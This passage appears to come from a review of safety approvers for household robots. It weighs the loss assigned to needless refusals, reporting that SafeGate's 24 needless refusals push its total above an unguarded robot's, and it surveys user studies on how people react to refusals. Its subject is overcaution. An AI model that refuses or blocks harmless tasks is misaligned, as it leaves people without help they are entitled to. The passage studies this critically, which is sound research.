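No comparison so far holds both the planner and the share of hazards missed fixed. The six-approver benchmark uses the same planner throughout but lets the share of hazards missed vary, so results for a permissive approver and a strict one can differ for reasons unrelated to their design.

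### How people react to a refusal

The acceptable number of needless refusals also depends on the people who live with the robot. Derner cites a user study by Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (2026), which reports that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. If so, refusing a clear instruction may deserve a higher loss than 4. Derner also tried a set of values in which this loss is 8. With those values, SafeGate's total in the example above rises to about 239, more than the unguarded robot's 200, because of its 24 needless refusals. The figure of 24 is based on only two rejections among 83 safe tasks, so a larger test could easily reverse the comparison.

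A general preference for robots that try a task doesn't show what people want when trying could hurt someone. Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* (2025) tested that situation with 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24. Each participant read about ten unsafe commands. The robot either complied, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered a safer alternative, and participants rated its response on measures such as appropriateness, trust and blame. Offering an alternative is worth testing because it lets a robot decline the dangerous act and still try to help. But since all the commands were unsafe, the study can't show how people react to a refusal they know is unnecessary.

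*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for chatbots to refuse requests from users with different motives, in a study of 480 people. A similar study of robots would need to include harmless requests and last long enough for the novelty to wear off, because someone may forgive one needless question about a bottle of water but not the fiftieth.

A preference for robots that attempt tasks is also compatible with having an approver. In the bottle errand, the robot could fetch the bottle and wait outside the bedroom while it asks what the bottle contains, since only the handover depends on the answer.
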